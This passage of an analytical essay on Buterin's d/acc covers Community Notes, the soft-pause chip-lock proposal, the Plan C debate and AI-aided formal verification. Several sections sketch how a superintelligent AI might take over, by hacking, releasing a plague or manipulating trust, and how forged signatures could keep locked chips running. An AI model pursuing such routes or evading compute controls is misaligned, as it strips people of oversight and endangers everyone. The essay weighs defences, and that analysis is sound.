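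X has tried to fix this with AI. Since September 2025, anyone who passes certain quality checks has been able to run an AI program that proposes notes, though human contributors still decide which notes appear by rating them. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, built the largest of these programs. In June 2026 it wrote 52 percent of the notes that raters found helpful, while its notes received only 22 percent of all ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, it was first 60 percent of the time.

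For d/acc this is a mixed success. The judging is still spread across many people, and the program's code is public, but one company's software now writes more than half of the notes the public sees. Its developers also trained it on what raters liked before. That should make it good at writing notes that raters agree on, but raters can agree on something false, a danger Wojcik and colleagues recognized from the start. An outside check of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found 97 percent of them entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers.

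Organized groups can also vote a good note off the site. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The person who wrote the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and after about a day it had lost that status. New raters make this easier, because the model treats them as politically neutral until it has enough of their ratings to estimate their leaning.

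Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, adjusted for viewpoint, have matched the eventual estimates of quality. On 45 million real ratings, their method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy on busy notes, and it was more robust to simulated attacks. However, raters gain influence by agreeing with the emerging consensus, so someone who keeps noticing errors that everyone else misses would lose influence.

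### Where the word "defence" stops fitting

Buterin also praises pol.is, an older tool with an algorithm similar to that of Community Notes. It finds statements that otherwise opposed groups within a community both accept. Pol.is is less clearly defensive than Community Notes, because there may be no attacker, only people trying to make up their minds together. Buterin admits that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" such tools into the category, and suggests "democracy acceleration" as a better description.

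Buterin's experience with Ethereum shows why he wanted d/acc to include tools for collective decision-making. In 2016 and 2017, when the Ethereum community was split over several decisions, a tool called Carbonvote helped developers see what people wanted. But it weighted votes by the number of coins each voter held, so a few wealthy holders dominated the result. Buterin thinks a better version could combine several signs of community membership, such as attending events and contributing to the software.

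Pol.is would be hard to fit into Sandbrink and colleagues' framework, which begins with a specific risk. Yet Buterin presents d/acc as a descendant of their work. He reproduces the figure from their 2022 paper and tells effective altruists that d/acc is a "re-branding" of differential technology development "with a greater emphasis on liberal and democratic values". He also tells followers of e/acc that d/acc is a subspecies of e/acc, so some of this is salesmanship. Still, the connection is real. The people he thanks for comments include Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk.

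Buterin adds a condition about power. Sandbrink and colleagues could count a vaccine as defensive regardless of who controlled the formula, but Buterin wants the formula to be public and the vaccine simple enough to make locally. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) doubts that openness spreads power as much as this suggests. Anyone may modify an open-source browser, but only a tiny fraction of people have the skill and time to do it, so control stays with the toolmakers.

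### Does better defence last?

One objection is that the offence-defence balance (how easy a technology makes attack compared with protection) rarely changes for long, because attackers and defenders both adopt new tools and their gains roughly cancel out. If so, speeding up defence would help very little.

One reply, suggested by Buterin's environmental examples, is that a balance that looks steady may depend on constant effort by defenders, just as the air and the ozone layer recovered because people kept working on them. He also notes that anyone able to hack into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has remained safe for over a decade. That is good evidence that defence can hold against determined thieves, though cryptography gives defenders an unusual mathematical advantage that they lack when protecting human lungs.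 The history of Community Notes, with its new algorithm, Telegram campaigns and now proposed repairs, looks more typical, because defence there takes continual work.

Nielsen worries that no amount of continued spending on defense would help against "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make once anyone knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such technologies exist. If some do, he thinks the only safe course is probably never to discover them, and d/acc has no method for preventing their discovery.

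A second objection is that strong defence in one domain does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker who finds computers well protected can turn to biology. Buterin grants that defensive technology does not work everywhere, since nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armour. He also treats superintelligent AI as a separate problem that his four domains do not solve. He answers the rest of the objection by asking for progress in all four domains at once.

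The objection matters more when an attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose each of the four domains carries an independent 1 percent chance of disaster per year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 3.9 percent, and halving the risk in biology alone lowers it to about 3.5 percent, a modest gain. Against an attacker who always picks the weakest point, the same work might gain nothing. Even if every human attacker switched to another domain, though, clean air would be worth having because it would reduce the risk from natural pandemics and laboratory accidents.

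### Who would pay for it?

Buterin tells developers to build profitable things but to be more selective about what they build. Nielsen likes the message but asks how the market would have to change for people to follow it, and he finds no answer in Buterin's essay. Safety and security are largely public goods, which also benefit people who don't pay for them, so companies supply too little of them.

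In his manifesto, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces, and he takes this as proof that innovation is philanthropy. But a share that small is discouraging to a company deciding what to build. If a new air-cleaning system cost $100 million to develop and was worth $2 billion to society, a company that kept 2 percent would earn $40 million and lose $60 million. Nielsen thinks something like this happened with the COVID-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the benefit, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

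Balvi's open-source rule makes this harder. It spreads protection widely, as d/acc intends, but it also lets competitors copy whatever Balvi funds, which removes one of the usual reasons for a company to invest. A government can change what is profitable, as in Nielsen's example of a carbon price. A public buyer that promised in advance to pay for clean indoor air could have a similar effect. Buterin is willing to accept some government intervention but leaves open what form it should take.

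## Can d/acc cope if superintelligent AI arrives soon?

In 2023 Buterin did not expect his four kinds of defence to solve the problem of superintelligent AI. In *My techno-optimism* he describes AI as a new type of mind rather than one more invention like the telephone or the gun. He says it could overtake human intelligence and become the dominant species on Earth, much as humans surpassed monkeys.

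Buterin writes that climate change, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave parts of civilization standing, but a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. He also dislikes many futures in which everyone survives. If machines make all the important decisions, he thinks people will be little more than pets, and he doubts that people could control such machines for long. He compares the machines' position to that of an adult who is the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. Most adults could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set them free.

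### One superintelligence or many?

Some people who fear AI want a single multinational project to build it. Buterin objects that people don't seem to trust any particular institution with so much power. He cites nine online polls in which he asked whether people would rather have one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. The groups included a company, a government and a multinational body. A majority chose delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them.

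Buterin admits that each poll was small but thinks the uniform results make up for it. Their uniformity does make chance an unlikely explanation, but people who answer his polls probably distrust central power more than most, and repeating a poll with a similar audience doesn't remove that bias. The polls also left out the possibility of a race among several companies. And enforcing a ten-year delay would give somebody some of the power that the respondents did not want anyone to have.

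Opponents of a single project often hope for many AIs of similar strength, so that none can dominate. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last, because he has seen how much work it takes to maintain one in Ethereum. The network is safer when no single program runs on more than half of the computers that secure it. The leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent only because people made a deliberate effort to reduce its share. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead too fast for any such effort to stop it.

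Buterin would rather build tools that extend human thought. For example, an artist and an AI might take turns improving a picture, instead of the artist typing one request and accepting the result. Later, brain-computer interfaces could cut the delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers.

Buterin's own argument about competition is a problem for the early stages of this plan. He expects civilizations that let machines take charge to outperform those that insist on human control. A faster connection does not make the human brain think faster, so a person working with a much quicker AI would either slow it down or approve plans she had no time to check. Competitors would be tempted to do without human oversight. Uploading might remove this bottleneck, but it is a long way off.

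### The short-timelines objection

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said d/acc might be fine if strong AI were fifty years away. But if AI could match people's general abilities in three years and become superintelligent in another three, they argued, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down the dangerous ones. In January 2025 Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

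His examples of recovery have a related weakness. London's air was dirtiest in the late nineteenth century, and it was still decades from being clean at the time of the Great Smog of 1952. Governments protected the ozone layer only after chemicals had damaged it. In both cases people survived the harm, learned from it and fixed it. Nobody would be left to do that after an extinction, so defences against a superintelligence have to work the first time.

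Some d/acc technologies could still help. Buterin suggests that an AI trying to take over the world might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it and distrust one another. Defences against human hackers, disease and deception would make each of these harder. But a superintelligence might find another route, and most of these defences would take more than six years to spread around the world. So in 2025 he proposed two ways to gain time.

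### Who should pay for the damage?

Buterin would start with legal liability for harm, which does not depend on how a model is developed, because he thinks more specific rules go out of date quickly. California's bill SB-1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, and other developers began to use more of their computing power to run models than to train them.

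Buterin likes the idea of making users liable, since they decide what an AI does. Users would then prefer tools that follow their instructions closely, and developers would have less reason to build AIs that act on their own. But many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding the companies that offer or develop the AI responsible. His most original suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a disaster. A data centre or a biology laboratory would then have a financial reason to secure its machines before any attack.

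Liability works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the firm's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so liability gives it far too little reason to be careful. No one could enforce liability after human extinction. Buterin points out that liability also does not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

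### How long would a soft pause last?

If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. One way to carry out what he calls a soft pause would be to put a lock in every industrial AI chip, but not in ordinary laptops. A locked chip would stop working unless it received signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the three bodies could not keep the chips of one country's army running while shutting down all others.

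Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could start a pause by refusing. This makes it hard for the other two to ignore a warning, but it also lets one body stop the world's data centres by mistake or to win an unrelated dispute.

Better methods would gradually offset the effect of the pause. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, and the pause divides the available power by *k*. Developers get back to where they started after *h* × log₂(*k*) months. A 90 percent cut (*k* = 10) takes 3.3 halvings to offset, and a 99 percent cut (*k* = 100) takes 6.6.

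Buterin's 2025 essay contains a rough guide to *h*. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. If we assume the supercomputer is a million times as powerful as the laptop, that means about 20 halvings in 60 months, or one every three months. Some of that progress would come from better laptops, so the halving time for methods alone should be longer.

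| Halving time *h* | 90% cut offset after | 99% cut offset after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |

At the fastest rate, neither cut would last two years, and the smaller one would wear off within the first year. At the six-month rate, a 99 percent cut would easily outlast the pause.

The formula probably underestimates the length of a pause in one respect, because researchers need computing power to test new methods and would progress more slowly without it. But it also leaves out hidden chips, which would shorten the pause. It doesn't account for Buterin's other reason for the cut, that an AI already fighting for control would be easier to beat with a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

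The end of the pause could be dangerous too. With a halving time of three months, methods would become 16 times as efficient in a year. Under a 99 percent cut, developers would finish that year with the equivalent of 16 percent of their original computing power. When the chips came back on, that would suddenly jump to 16 times the original. The year would help only if people used it to prepare. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. That seems optimistic for jobs such as replacing the ventilation in millions of buildings.

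A soft pause would also take years to set up, because chips without locks would keep running. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock. Unlocked chips would still make up a tenth of the total after 3.3 years and a hundredth after 6.6 years. On the critics' six-year timetable, a rule adopted immediately would allow a 90 percent cut in time, but a 99 percent cut would come slightly too late. Governments could act sooner by registering existing chips and checking where they were, another approach Buterin mentions. But they would then have to rely on legal orders to shut the chips down, and he fears that such orders would exempt the military.

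### The argument over Plan C

By late 2026 Buterin was arguing about what to do if no such pause happened. In *Against SURA* (2026), the influential blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes two plans. He prefers Plan A, a global pause. Plan C is his fallback if the race goes on. The companies that take safety most seriously would build up as long a lead as possible, then pause together just before superintelligence. They would use the lead for research on alignment, making an AI's goals match human values, and release the result just before their rivals caught up.

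Alexander calls this dangerous, but he can't think of a better plan if governments fail to agree. Its main attraction is that almost superintelligent AIs could help researchers study alignment. He objects to what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the position that safety-minded companies should stop and their employees should quit even if everyone else carries on. He thinks this would sacrifice the fallback for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

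In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replies that Plan C violates a principle he learned from Alexander's own essays. Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin concludes that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. If every laboratory that thinks itself the most responsible speeds up to get ahead of the others, they end up racing. He therefore sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls to win the AI race, although he finds Alexander's version much more thoughtful.

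The same principle led Buterin to d/acc. A vaccine or an air filter protects people regardless of who is in charge, whereas a lead in AI helps them only if whoever holds it can be trusted.

Alexander replies that he also wants a mutual pause, but he rejects giving up when bargaining fails. He supports nuclear disarmament by treaty, but would not ask one country to scrap its weapons while its enemies kept theirs, or ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace (2026) quotes this reply at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and thinks the comparisons miss the danger of what is being built. He imagines a militia that plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, then hand power back. Even if the government had stopped the cartels, it would still have good reason to arrest the militia.

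The choice between these comparisons depends largely on whether a careful company's superintelligence would be much safer than a careless one's. If it would, the careful company could make things worse by leaving the race, but who wins matters much less if alignment is too hard to solve in the time available. That time could be very short. Alexander's example leads are two and six months, compared with one to two years for Buterin's soft pause. But a few companies could carry out Plan C, while the soft pause needs chip makers and governments to cooperate.

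Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes an option that neither plan includes. One company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and starts again if no one follows. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would test whether rivals are willing to stop. Irving concedes that companies would find it hard to judge whether the test had worked, because the evidence would be ambiguous. Even so, his proposal weakens Alexander's case, because a company can stop first without promising to stay stopped.

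According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin's alternative is to spread defensive AI tools widely, and he suggests dividing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, among several jurisdictions. No single organization would then hold the whole model. Like the three signatures, this would make powerful AI depend on cooperation. He also sympathizes with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their weights. Publishing weights is harder to combine with a soft pause, because people could keep running the models on consumer computers, which his lock does not restrict.

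### Does AI help attackers or defenders?

Computer security offers some early evidence on whether defences can keep up. In January 2025 Buterin expected a great deal from formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program matches a precise description of what it should do. He thought this could protect Ethereum and make computers harder for a superintelligent AI to hack. Until recently, though, such proofs took experts years to write.

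AI has made formal proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that computers run, so they would catch errors introduced when a compiler translates the code people write.

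Zero-knowledge proofs, which Buterin favours for protecting privacy, have also benefited. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits spent six months using AI agents to build tools for checking Miden, a new system based on such proofs. The tools found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. The agents also produced 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library were correct.

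The same abilities help attackers. The Anthropic researchers say AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs that fill most software. An attacker needs only one bug, while a defender has to protect everything an attacker can reach. A proof rules out a whole class of attacks until someone changes the code, so AI may eventually favour defenders. But attackers could do a lot of damage before most important software has been verified.

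Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things by "verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs. A proof covers only the properties someone thought to write down. For example, it can show that a program implements a cipher correctly without showing that the cipher is hard to break.

That gap became important in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) had reported Buterin's warning about this danger in October. The discovery weakens one of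 the best arguments for d/acc, the mathematical advantage that cryptography gives defenders.

Defenders were lucky that the ciphers cryptographers had built to withstand quantum computers were ready, because these use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Having a defence ready in advance is close to what the differential idea recommends, although the cryptographers were preparing for a different threat. Getting everyone to switch is now the hard part. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to switch and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Switching also can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied.

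Both sides of the Plan C argument can use this case. The companies that found the weaknesses had unreleased models that were more capable than their public ones, and they warned the US government before attackers could use the findings. Alexander hopes a careful company's lead will bring this kind of benefit. But Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the two companies are restricting access to the research. People elsewhere therefore have to trust the companies about how serious the problem is, and Buterin wants defences that don't depend on that kind of trust.

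His soft pause would depend on cryptography too. Anyone who could forge the three weekly signatures could keep the chips running, and an AI that was good at breaking ciphers might be able to. The chips would need a signature scheme based on the newer mathematics, and a secure way to replace that scheme if an AI broke it as well.
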